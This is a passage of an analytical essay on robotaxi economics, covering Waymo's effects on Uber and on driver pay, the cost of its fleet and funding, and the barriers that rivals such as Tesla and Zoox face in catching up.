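Uber trips fell by almost the same proportion in both groups. The people who took up Waymo went from 18.6 Uber trips each to about 16, while their combined Lyft and Waymo rides rose from about 4 to 9. At face value, nearly all of their Waymo rides were additional, and Uber lost almost no trips to Waymo.

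That probably understates Uber's losses to Waymo. People choose whether to try Waymo, and someone who has just sold a car or started going out more is likely to take more rides of every kind and to try a new app. Without Waymo, that person's Uber trips might have gone up, in which case Uber lost growth that a comparison with other riders cannot show. The sample is also small and made up of unusually heavy users, who took 72% more Uber trips than the comparison group before they tried Waymo, so later customers could behave quite differently.

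The 13% fall among people who never used Waymo does not show that Uber is collapsing, either. The study began with established Uber riders, some of whom would be expected to lose interest or move away, and it did not count new riders.

### Drivers' work and pay in Los Angeles

Gridwise has found that drivers in Waymo's cities are less busy than drivers elsewhere, which suggests that Waymo's rides are not all new. Its October 2026 analysis of Los Angeles found that drivers there had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to a summary for the local news site LAist (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*).

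That before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate Waymo's effect from anything else that changed in Los Angeles over the same period. Total pay also fell partly because drivers worked fewer hours. Average hours and pay fall whether drivers cut back from 40 hours a week to 30 because they get too few requests or because they have found better jobs, but only the first group has been hurt by the change.

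Gridwise's earlier work (Gridwise Analytics, 2026) offers a better comparison because it sets cities with robotaxis against the whole country. It used driver data from 2024 through 2025 for Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Trips per hour of work fell 5.3% in those cities and 2.6% nationwide. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* reports changes in drivers' hourly pay before expenses for three of the cities.

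| | Change in hourly pay over a year |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −3.7% |
| San Francisco | −1.7% |
| Phoenix | −0.4% |
| United States | +1.8% |

Los Angeles also did worst on trips per hour, which fell by nearly 10%. If Waymo is responsible, the one-year change should be worst where its presence grew most that year. The ranking fits that growth better than it fits Waymo's share, which is about the same in all three places. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so drivers there had years to adjust. Its public service in Los Angeles began only in 2024 and grew from almost nothing during the period Gridwise measured.

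Other causes are still plausible. Trips per hour fell across the country, including in places with no robotaxis, so something else was reducing drivers' work, possibly an increase in the number of drivers. Underscore_SF points out that more people began driving in the San Francisco region during and after the pandemic, just as Waymo was expanding. In Austin and Phoenix, drivers spent slightly more of their time with a passenger aboard. The size of the effect, though not its direction, also varies a good deal with the period. An earlier Gridwise study, reported in The Rideshare Guy's *Data Shows Robotaxis Are Already Cutting Into Driver Pay*, found larger falls in hourly pay, of 3.8% to 6.9% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, against a rise of 1.0% in cities without robotaxis.

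Waymo serves only part of Los Angeles, a little over 310 square kilometres in September 2026 by Herger's figures, so a more convincing test would compare drivers inside that area with those just outside it. If Waymo is responsible, work should have declined much faster for the drivers inside. This comparison would somewhat understate the effect, because drivers move between the two areas.

Waymo's arrival probably accounts for some of the lost work, and Gridwise's figures are hard to reconcile with YipitData's suggestion that Uber loses almost no trips to Waymo. But a fall of a few per cent in hourly pay is far from Kalanick's prediction, and it has not made Ubers cheaper for riders.

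### Wuhan

In Wuhan, robotaxis were cheaper than human-driven rides. Press reports from July 2024 gave the price of a 10-kilometre trip as 4 to 16 yuan (roughly $0.55 to $2.20) with Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, and 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver. Taxi drivers protested that the service was taking their livelihoods, and a local taxi company petitioned the city's transport authorities to restrict it.

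Baidu had only a few hundred cars in a city of more than 13 million people, so by the reasoning in the example above it could have filled them at a much higher fare. It was discounting heavily to build a customer base. The 2024 fares are therefore poor evidence of what driverless rides cost to provide at the time, though they show how quickly a small fleet with very low prices can alarm the people it competes with.

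Changes in Wuhan's fares and taxi drivers' incomes since then are harder to establish. Baidu's statement that its cars there were breaking even by late 2024 suggests that the deepest discounts did not last, since a 4-yuan fare could hardly cover a ride's share of the cost of even a $30,000 car. But Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen broke even on about 15 yuan a ride, which is less than the cheapest human-driven trip in the Wuhan comparison, though the rides may have been shorter. A Chinese operator could therefore keep undercutting taxis without losing money on each car. Waymo, whose vehicles cost several times as much, has not yet tried to do so in California.

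## What does it cost to build the technology and the fleet?

The driving system costs far more to develop than the cars cost to buy. Waymo has probably spent more than $15 billion since 2009, only a small part of it on its 4,000 cars. Another 16,000 cars, with chargers, should cost between $2.3 billion and $3.7 billion.

A new robotaxi firm faces three costs. The first is developing a driving system, which mostly means years of salaries, computing and test driving. That money is sunk, because nobody will pay much for a driving system that doesn't work. The second is buying cars and equipping depots, though the firm can resell or borrow against some of these assets. The third is covering losses in each new city until the service attracts enough riders.

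Company accounts combine the three costs. An annual loss includes engineers' pay, wear on the cars and the cost of underused service in new cities, and the money a firm raises from investors pays for all of it. Adding Waymo's losses to its fundraising would therefore count the same dollars twice.

### What Waymo has spent

Alphabet does not publish a lifetime total for Waymo. In Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, a Waymo financial analyst testified that the project cost $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015. For later years, the best guide is the money Waymo has raised. Its first round with outside investors raised $3.2 billion (Waymo, 2020). The next raised $2.5 billion from Alphabet and a dozen others (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's Waymo raises massive $2.5B round to develop autonomous vehicles*, 2021). A third raised $5.6 billion and was led by Alphabet, which had pledged up to $5 billion over several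 years (Fortune, 2024).

| Date | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.2 billion | Shares |
| 2021 | $2.5 billion | Shares |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Shares |
| February 2026 | $16 billion | Shares |
| October 2026 | $5 billion | Loan |

Waymo's first three rounds raised $11.3 billion, most of which it had presumably spent by February 2026, when it went back to investors for more. Adding the $1.1 billion from the early years brings the total to $12.4 billion. That excludes everything Alphabet spent between 2016 and 2019 and everything Waymo has spent in 2026, so more than $15 billion is a cautious estimate.

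Harrison (2025), in *The Trillion-Dollar Battle To Build a Robotaxi Empire*, says the industry has spent "probably $100 billion" on driverless cars and thinks only Waymo has much to show for it. That total is a guess, but the two largest American failures give some idea of how companies lost the money.

### Argo AI and Cruise

Argo AI was a Pittsburgh start-up that developed a driving system for Ford and Volkswagen. Ford pledged $1 billion in 2017. Volkswagen committed $2.6 billion in 2020, of which $1 billion was cash and the rest was its own self-driving unit. Argo had commitments of about $3.6 billion when it closed in October 2022.

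Ford said in its results for that quarter that it made the decision because Argo had failed to attract new investors and Ford wanted to spend its money on driver-assistance features it could sell sooner. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself.

Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on its stake in Argo, which was more than it had pledged because it had marked up the stake's value when Volkswagen invested. The write-off is therefore a poor measure of the cash Ford lost. Ford had already recovered some cash by selling $500 million of Argo shares to Volkswagen. It also hired about 550 of Argo's staff to work on hands-free motorway driving, but nobody bought Argo's driving system as a going concern.

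Cruise got much further. General Motors bought it in 2016 and put in more than $10 billion over the next eight years. In February 2022, according to Harrison, Cruise became the first company to run robotaxis in a major city. The cars drove only in parts of San Francisco, between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

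In its announcement, GM blamed the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, added that running a robotaxi fleet was expensive and not GM's core business. GM kept the engineers and the software for its own driver-assistance system, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. One outside investor, SoftBank, had got out in time only because GM bought its stake for $2.1 billion in 2022.

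In both cases, the owners stopped mainly because of how much more they would have to spend. That was rational, since the money already spent was a sunk cost. GM had put in $10 billion, but spending another $10 billion would have made sense only if that was a good investment in its own right.

The owner's wealth also mattered. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, which reduced GM's adjusted operating profit by about 18%, to $12.4 billion. The division of Alphabet that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*), about 5% of what Alphabet would otherwise have made. GM also had an accident to deal with, but even without one it would have found a long programme of this size much harder to sustain than Alphabet would.

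### Buying 16,000 cars

Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter described the plan, and Waymo had not commented on it.

Waymo's 2026 target looks harder to meet than its 2027 target. When the report came out on 19 October, Waymo had 73 days to add 4,000 cars, or about 55 a day. It then has a year to add another 12,000, or about 33 a day. Unless thousands of cars are already built and waiting for permits, depots or sensors, Waymo could easily miss the 2026 target and still meet the 2027 one.

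The cost depends mostly on the price per car.

| Cost per car | Basis | 16,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Tesla's target, and just above Baidu's cost | $0.5 billion |
| $50,000 | Illustration | $0.8 billion |
| $100,000 | Illustration | $1.6 billion |
| $130,000 | Low estimate for Waymo in late 2025 | $2.1 billion |
| $150,000 | The worked example for California | $2.4 billion |
| $200,000 | High estimate for Waymo in late 2025 | $3.2 billion |

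The true figure may be below $2.1 billion, since sensors keep getting cheaper and Waymo is moving to a newer vehicle, a van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Waymo also announced in August that it had built its own robotaxi chip (Dina 2026, *Complement our equity financing with debt*), which may lower the price of the computers.

Chargers would add about $15,000 to $30,000 per car, or $240 million to $480 million for the 16,000 cars, if the following assumptions hold. A car that drives 60,000 miles a year covers 164 miles a day and, at 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile, uses about 66 kilowatt-hours. A fast charger that delivers 60 kilowatts for 12 hours a day can supply about 11 such cars. If it costs $150,000 to install, that is about $14,000 per car. The cost could double if most of the cars have to charge in the same quiet hours before dawn.

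Together, the cars and chargers would cost $2.3–3.7 billion. Waymo can rent depots, so depots would add mainly to its yearly costs. The worked example uses $20,000 per car per year for depot space, cleaning and staff, which would add $320 million a year for the new cars. Stumpf points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo will also need more remote operators, though in the worked example they cost only $3,000 per car per year, or $48 million a year for all the new cars.

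The $5 billion loan would pay for all of this. It comes to $312,500 per additional car, well above the highest estimate for a car and its charger. This is consistent with DiMauro's report that Waymo would spend only some of the loan on the fleet.

If the expansion failed, Waymo would get back part of this money. Other electric fleets could use the chargers, and a delivery company might buy the vans. The sensors and computers are worth much less to a buyer without a driving system to run on them. A $150,000 robotaxi is therefore weaker security for a loan than a $150,000 lorry, which hundreds of haulage firms could use immediately. A robotaxi's resale value would rise if several companies sold driving systems that worked in the same vehicle, but Waymo would then have more competitors.

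### Losses at Other Bets

Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets. The yearly figures below come from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. The last row adds Alphabet's (2026) figures for the first half of 2026 to Hong's figures for the third quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
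| 2024 | $1.6 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2025 | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $1.2 billion | $5.9 billion |

Other Bets lost $22 billion in less than four years, but not all of it was Waymo's. The segment also includes internet services, health businesses, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and X, Alphabet's research laboratory for ambitious projects. Alphabet does not break down the loss by business.

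Accounting also explains part of the jump in 2025. Alphabet's 2025 *Form 10-K* attributes $2.1 billion of the loss to a charge for Waymo employees' pay, based on the estimated value of Waymo's stock. Pay linked to that stock costs more when Waymo's valuation rises, but Waymo did not spend $2.1 billion more on engineering. Excluding the charge, the division lost $5.4 billion.

Other Bets' losses have kept growing, and were 52% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Alphabet attributed the first-half increase to employees' pay, fees to outside companies and smaller items.

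The revenue of Other Bets is almost useless as a guide to Waymo. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, yet the division's revenue fell. At $20 a ride, Waymo would have brought in about $300 million, or a fifth of the division's revenue. That revenue should soon become a better guide, because Alphabet has agreed to move its internet provider, GFiber, into a new company in which it will keep just under half the shares. Alphabet expects to complete the deal in late 2026.

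Waymo's established cars probably cause little of Other Bets' loss, which is running at about $8 billion a year. In the worked example, a car in California costs $90,000 a year to own and run. If it gives 20 rides a day at Waymo's average Bay Area fare of $19.69, it brings in about $144,000 a year, or $54,000 more than it costs. If all 4,000 cars did equally well, the surplus would be $215 million a year, though cars in the newer cities surely do less well. Nearly all of the loss must therefore come from development, overheads, expansion and Alphabet's other businesses.

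### The cost of a new city

Expansion is the part of the loss that a new entrant would have to repeat in each city. Starting service in an American city costs $15–30 million by BCG's estimate, and the entrant then has to wait for riders.

Suppose Waymo sends 200 cars to a new city. In the first year, each car gives 10 rides a day instead of 20 and drives 35,000 miles. Each still costs $72,000 a year for the vehicle, insurance and depot, plus $10,500 to run. At $19.69 a ride, each car brings in about $71,900, so it loses about $10,600. The fleet loses $2.1 million, which is small compared with the cost of opening the city.

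Hong counts 15 more American cities that Waymo lists as coming next. If each costs $15 million to $30 million to open and loses $2 million in its first year, the total is between $255 million and $480 million. That is less than Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, loses in a quarter.

An entrant would lose more if it arrived after a price cut. If fares in the same city fell to $12, roughly what a ride costs in the worked example, each half-busy car would lose $38,700 a year. A fleet of 200 would lose $7.7 million a year, and a national fleet of 15,000 would lose $580 million. The losses would continue as long as the cars stayed half-busy, so a firm with a busy fleet could use low fares to make entry much more expensive. Waymo's fares suggest it has not tried this.

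### Who pays for Waymo

Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced the $16 billion round in February, led by Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia. The round valued Waymo at $126 billion including the new money, nearly triple the $45 billion valuation Harrison gives for October 2024, 16 months earlier.

Most of the money came from Alphabet, however. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that the parent would contribute $13 billion, and Alphabet's annual report confirms that it supplied "the significant majority". If the $13 billion is right, the outside investors together put in about $3 billion and bought 2.4% of the company. A few investors accepted the $126 billion valuation for a small stake, alongside a parent that invested far more, so it is weaker evidence of Waymo's value than the price of a publicly traded stock would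 be.

Those investors were paying for a lasting advantage. The $126 billion valuation works out to $31.5 million for each of Waymo's 4,000 cars, about 200 times what a car costs. A partner at Dragoneer said in the announcement that Waymo drove better than any competing system and that "we believe that lead will endure". The valuation would make little sense if he expected rivals to catch up in two years, though an investor who has just bought shares has good reason to sound confident.

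Waymo raised $21 billion in 2026, counting the loan. That would cover about two and a half years of losses at the third-quarter rate for all of Other Bets. If the losses do not shrink, Waymo will need more money before the end of the decade, and Alphabet will probably have to provide most of it. Alphabet can afford to, since it held $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, but its shareholders may be less willing. Its market value fell by $482 billion in one day in October. Analysts blamed the search business, but Hong thinks shareholders were also punishing Alphabet for how much it spends.

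### The price of the loan

Waymo first asked lenders about borrowing $2–3 billion, according to Octus' *Driverless Taxi Service Waymo Seeking Up to $3B From Private Lenders*. By early September it wanted more than $3 billion, and in October it borrowed $5 billion from 13 lenders, led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. Dina, citing Bloomberg, gives the interest rate as 5.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate for the safest short-term borrowing. Browning (2026) noted in *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* that Waymo's announcement left out the rate, the repayment date and the other terms.

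Alphabet pays much less to borrow under its existing credit lines, 1.5 to 2.25 percentage points over a standard American benchmark. If Waymo's loan uses the same benchmark, Waymo pays 3 to 3.75 points more than its parent, or an extra $150–190 million a year on $5 billion. Alphabet almost certainly did not guarantee the loan, because if it had, lenders would have charged close to Alphabet's own rate.

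A simple formula gives a rough upper limit on the risk that lenders saw:

**extra interest = yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default**

If lenders expected to lose half their money in a default, 5.25 points of extra interest would cover a default risk of 10.5% a year. The actual risk must be lower, because lenders also want payment for tying up money in a loan that is hard to sell. If that accounts for 2 of the 5.25 points, the implied risk is 6.5% a year, which makes the loan risky but far from desperate.

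The interest rate looks high for a company valued at $126 billion in February. Lenders are repaid before shareholders, so selling Waymo for even a tenth of that valuation would cover the $5 billion debt in full. Lenders probably worry that Waymo cannot pay the interest from its own profits and depends on continued funding from Alphabet and other investors. If that funding stopped, as Ford's and GM's did for their driverless ventures, Waymo might be worth very little to anyone else.

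Waymo's fleet could not reassure lenders much, because its 4,000 cars cost about $600 million new, at $150,000 each, and even 20,000 would cost only $3 billion. One of Octus's sources said lenders were attracted by Waymo's intellectual property and the large sums shareholders had put in. They were therefore lending mostly against the driving system and Alphabet's commitment to it, the same kinds of assets that turned out to be nearly unsellable at Argo.

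Still, demand for the loan was strong. In September, TMTPost's *Waymo据悉拟首次举债融资超30亿美元，Pimco、黑石等参与* reported that the loan would probably be unrated and might cost 5 percentage points or more over the benchmark. Waymo borrowed at least $2 billion more than it first wanted, at close to that rate. Octus had described even the smaller loan Waymo first sought as among the largest ever for a company with negative EBITDA. A start-up with the same losses but no rich parent would probably have had to pay more interest or sell shares instead.

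### The bill that keeps rivals out

The cost of the cars is only a small barrier to entry. A firm with 500 robotaxis has roughly the same vehicle cost per ride as one with 50,000, apart from bulk discounts, and it can add cars gradually as it finds riders. It can also open one city at a time and stop if the first goes badly. Development is a larger barrier because a firm has to pay for nearly all of it before selling its first driverless ride, and the cost is the same however many cars it ends up running.

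If an entrant has to spend $10 billion to develop a driving system and its investors want a 10% annual return, it has to earn $1 billion a year on top of all its other costs. The table spreads that $1 billion over cars giving 20 rides a day and compares it with the cost of a $150,000 car, including the return on the money tied up in the car.

| Fleet | Development, per ride | Car, per ride |
|---|---|---|
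| 4,000 cars | $34.25 | $6.16 |
| 20,000 cars | $6.85 | $6.16 |
| 100,000 cars | $1.37 | $6.16 |

At Waymo's current fares, a ride in the worked example brings in about $7.36 more than it costs, so the entrant would need about 18,600 busy cars to earn its $1 billion. If Waymo cut its fare to $15 in response, the margin would fall to $2.67 and the entrant would need about 51,300 cars, which would cost $7.7 billion to buy.

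The price cut would hurt Waymo too, but it has already paid for most of its development and can ignore that money when it sets fares. An entrant that hasn't yet spent the $10 billion has to count it and may reasonably decide to stay out. A sunk cost can therefore protect the firm that paid it first, even if Waymo's shareholders never get a good return on their investment.

The protection is much weaker against a rival that has already paid for development or can reach the same quality for less. If development cost $2 billion, the entrant would need only about 3,700 busy cars at today's fares, fewer than Waymo has now.

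## What would stop a second firm from catching up?

Waymo's best protection so far has been the difficulty of making a driving system work, even for firms that can afford to develop one. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, the count of miles without a safety monitor starts on 22 January 2026, more than five years later. Once a rival has a working system, most of the other barriers are lower. A few hundred cars are enough to offer quick pickups in one city, carmakers are willing to supply them, and riders switch apps easily. Permits are a serious obstacle only in some states.

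### Driving data and experience

Every mile a robotaxi drives may reveal a situation its software handles badly. Engineers can correct the software for the whole fleet, so the firm with the most miles should have the best driving system. Most of this advantage applies everywhere, because software that copes with a fallen ladder in Phoenix will usually cope with one in Miami. When Waymo sent driverless cars into five more cities, it called the step "routine" in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025).

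Each extra mile adds less new information, though. If an event happens at random once every m miles on average, the chance that a fleet has encountered it at least once after N miles is 1 − e^(−N/m).

| Miles the fleet has driven | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 1 million | Once per 10 million | Once per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |
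| 270 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 93% |

The last row is Waymo's total at the end of June 2026. Finding events that are ten times rarer takes ten times as much driving, so a second firm with 10 million miles has already encountered nearly everything that one Waymo car encounters in a normal month. It lacks experience of events that happen less than once in several million miles.

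Those things still matter because some of them kill people. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so a car that drove perfectly except for one fatal mistake every 100 million miles would be only slightly safer than the average driver. Waymo is still running into surprises after its fleet has driven well over 100 million miles. In April 2026, one of its cars in Texas drove into flood water, and Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

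A follower can gain some of this experience without robotaxis by simulating rare events, and Tesla can also learn from the cars its customers drive. Tesla is also betting that a system trained mainly on examples of driving will spread to new cities faster than Waymo's, as Paxton explains in *Cybercab Scale-up* (2026). He points out that Wayve, a British developer with a similar approach, drove through 90 cities in 90 days.

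That is weak evidence about robotaxis, because Wayve had people at the wheel. Software that drives well in a new city with a person ready to take over can still be years from driving there without one. Tesla's expansion has been slower than it hoped. In May it had not yet opened in five of the seven cities it had promised for the first half of 2026, according to Electrek.

### A safety record

Regulators, insurers and nervous riders all want proof that a robotaxi is safe, and a firm can produce that proof only by driving. Most of the proof carries over from city to city, although a good record in Phoenix does little to show that a robotaxi is safe in snow.

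Waymo calculates that over its 270 million miles it had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply that Waymo had about 185 such crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with about 1,026, or 3.8 per million, for human drivers over the same distance.

These rates suggest roughly how soon a second firm could show that its cars are safer than human drivers. If they were as safe as Waymo's, the firm would expect 7 injury crashes in 10 million miles, compared with 38 for human drivers. Luck could hardly explain a gap that large. A thousand cars that each drive 60,000 miles a year, like those in the worked example for California, would cover 10 million miles in two months.

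Evidence on deaths takes far longer to gather than evidence on injuries. A firm would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars kill people less often than the average driver does, which would take the same thousand cars more than four years. Waymo's lead in safety evidence is therefore brief if regulators look at injuries but long if they look at deaths, and nobody knows which measure a cautious regulator will insist on.

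Tesla is a long way from either. In July its head of AI cited 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). At the human rate above, drivers would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about a quarter of the time. The claim could therefore be true even if the software is no better than an ordinary driver.

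Later reports are less favorable to Tesla but no easier to interpret. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. No one can fairly compare that count with Waymo's record without knowing how many miles the cars drove and how many of the crashes caused injuries. Motorhead, a blogger critical of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that federal reports show Tesla's robotaxi crashes rising faster than the miles its robotaxis drive.

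A good record is also easy to lose. One accident and its aftermath cost Cruise its California permits.

### Permits

States set most of the permit rules, and California's are strict. A company needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge for driverless rides there, and this year Waymo was still the only company doing so. The permits therefore protect Waymo from competitors in its largest market.

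In Texas, by contrast, a new law requires driverless companies to register with the state's motor vehicle department but leaves them free to add cars quickly. When the first public count came out in June, Waymo had 577 registered vehicles and Avride, which develops driving systems, had 317, according to *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026). Tesla first passed Waymo on 10 November, so the paperwork was not what had been holding it back. A week later Tesla had 1,507 vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

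Federal rules have been a bigger problem for Zoox, because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo avoided the problem by fitting sensors to ordinary cars. In August 2025, regulators let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles on public roads but not charge for rides. At the end of July 2026, Zoox became the first company allowed to charge for rides in a robotaxi without human controls (Reuters, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026). The rule cost Zoox about a year of revenue and still limits it to 2,500 new vehicles a year for two years (Inland News Today, *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026).

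The next firm with such a design may not have to wait, because regulators have proposed dropping the requirement for steering wheels and manual brake pedals in driverless cars, according to the Associated Press article *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). California could keep Waymo's rivals out for longer, but Waymo doesn't control that.

### Density in each city

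The density effect comes partly from geometry. Suppose a firm has n idle cars per square mile, scattered at random. On average, there is one car for every 1/n square miles, and a square of that area is 1/√n miles wide. The average distance from a rider to the nearest car is proportional to that width.

The exact figure takes one more step. The chance that no idle car is within r miles of a rider is e^(−πnr²). Adding up that chance over every distance from zero outwards gives the average distance to the nearest car:

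**average pickup distance = ∫₀^∞ e^(−πnr²) dr = 1 ÷ (2√n)**

Four times as many idle cars therefore halve the distance, and each added car helps less than the one before.

| Idle cars per square mile | Average distance | Time at 15 mph | Time saved by each added car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 miles | 2 minutes | |
| 4 | 0.25 miles | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| 16 | 0.13 miles | 30 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
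| 64 | 0.06 miles | 15 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

These are straight-line distances. Streets, traffic lights and one-way systems make real waits longer.

The best test of the square-root rule comes from New York. Rosaia (2024), in *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, recorded prices, waits and the positions of idle drivers on two ride-hailing platforms every few seconds from mid-May to mid-July 2019. The study area had about three quarters of the city's ride-hailing trips. Pickup time was inversely proportional to the density of idle drivers raised to the power 0.666, compared with 0.5 under the rule. Doubling the density therefore cuts the wait by about 37%, rather than 29%. (Rosaia describes the cut as half or slightly more, but the coefficient gives 37%.) Density helps somewhat more than the rule predicts, but its returns still diminish.

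| New York, 2019 | Larger platform | Smaller platform |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips | 75% | 25% |
| Average wait | 3.4 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Idle drivers per square kilometre | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Drivers' time with a passenger aboard | 56% | 46% |
| The same, in the Bronx | 51% | 34% |

The smaller platform had a third as many trips as the larger one, but its riders waited only 18 seconds longer because it had far more idle drivers per trip. The drivers bore most of the cost of that idle time, since neither platform paid them to wait.

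A robotaxi firm would bear the cost of idle car time itself. If its cars carried passengers 46% of the time while a rival's did so 56% of the time, it would need 22% more car time to provide the same rides. In the worked example, a car's fixed costs come to about $9.86 a ride, so the extra time would add about $2.14. That is a real disadvantage, but Waymo's fares are high enough that a follower could absorb it and still charge less.

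### How many fleets a city can support

Splitting the same idle cars among several equal fleets multiplies the pickup distance by the square root of the number of fleets. In a busy district with 16 idle cars per square mile, splitting them among four fleets would raise the average pickup time from 30 seconds to one minute. In a suburb with one idle car for every four square miles, the same split would raise it from four minutes to eight.

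Rosaia estimates that New Yorkers would pay from $31 an hour in the Bronx to about $46 in Midtown to avoid waiting. At $40 an hour, a rider would pay 33 cents to avoid the extra 30 seconds in the busy district and $2.67 to avoid the extra four minutes in the suburb. A dense centre can therefore support several fleets, while a suburb may have room for only one or two.

A small fleet can match a large fleet's wait times if it keeps a larger share of its cars idle. Waymo's service area in Los Angeles is about 120 square miles, so one idle car per square mile means about 120 idle cars, whatever the size of the fleet.

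| Cars in the fleet | Share of cars busy | Fixed cost per busy car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 67% | $296 |
| 900 | 87% | $227 |
| 1,800 | 93% | $211 |

Growing from 360 cars to 900 cuts the fixed cost by 23%, but doubling again cuts it by only another 7%. Rush hours complicate the calculation, since every fleet needs spare cars for them. Still, with about 900 cars in Los Angeles, the number Waymo has there now, a rival could reach the point where adding more saves little. At $150,000 each, those cars would cost $135 million.

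Most robotaxi fleets are still sparse enough that added density helps a lot. In May, Waymo was expanding to more than 1,400 square miles across 11 cities. Even its current 4,000 cars, including busy ones, would average fewer than three per square mile over that area. New York's larger platform had about 25 idle drivers per square mile. Waymo's greater density is therefore worth more today than it will be once both it and a rival have grown.

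Tesla shows how much a thin fleet lengthens waits. Its riders in the Bay Area waited about 2.6 times as long as Waymo's, which under the square-root rule implies about one seventh as many idle cars per square mile. In October, Tesla enlarged its Houston service area with only 34 cars to cover it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). By the same rule, doubling an area without adding cars makes the average pickup 41% longer.

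Firms can also gain density by sharing drivers or cars. Rosaia estimates that splitting New York's drivers and riders between two networks wasted 15% of drivers' hours, because a rider on one app could not get a closer driver who was waiting on the other. Half the drivers worked for both platforms in July 2019, but they were available on both at once for less than 5% of their idle time. In a simulated merger, waits fell 9% and fares rose 4%. When the two platforms instead competed on price but could both call on every idle driver, waits fell 10% and fares fell 1%. The efficiency gains from a merger were largest in the outer, less dense areas, where a small robotaxi fleet would struggle most. Two followers that took requests through one app could get much of the leader's density without either owning a huge fleet.

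The link between distance and waiting time in New York in 2019 should also hold for robotaxis, since a rider waits just as long for an empty Waymo half a mile away as for a Toyota with a driver. The simulated fares are less applicable to robotaxis, because they depend on human drivers who decide when to work, where to wait and which app to open. A robotaxi owner makes those decisions for every car and pays for the cars all night. New York is also unusually dense, and both platforms there had thousands of drivers, so the study cannot show how a fleet of 34 cars would fare.

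New York's ride-hailing market shows that a second network can last. Four apps were competing there by 2016, and two, Juno and Via, had closed by 2021. The remaining two, Uber and Lyft, have kept shares of roughly 75% and 25% since 2019.

### The supply of cars

A firm that can get thousands of suitable cars while its rivals wait for theirs can fill several cities first. This advantage applies everywhere, but Waymo is probably behind Tesla on it, because Waymo has to fit its sensors and computers to vehicles that another company builds, while Tesla has its own car factories. Tesla added 200 Cybercabs to the Texas register in one batch on 17 November and 285 on 26 November. Waymo's plan for 2027 requires about 33 new cars a day.

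Tesla also plans to spend €3 billion on its factory near Berlin, including a new plant that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, according to IT之家. If Tesla needs more than two years to build a plant when it already has the site and the design, a shortage of factory space could hold a rival back for about that long. But many rivals will not need a new plant, because they can get cars from an existing carmaker. Uber's agreement with the carmaker Lucid and the driving-system developer Nuro was originally for at least 20,000 Lucid SUVs, according to Gil's *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (2026).

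Software, rather than factory capacity, has limited Tesla so far. In May 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that hundreds of thousands of Teslas, and possibly more than a million, would be driving themselves in the US by the end of 2026. Tesla could easily have built that many cars, but the software was not ready, and by early December its robotaxi fleet had a little over 1,300.

### Riders' habits

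People tend to open the app they opened last time. It has their card details and home address, and they trust it to send a car. They keep the habit when they travel, but it helps a firm only in cities where the firm has cars.

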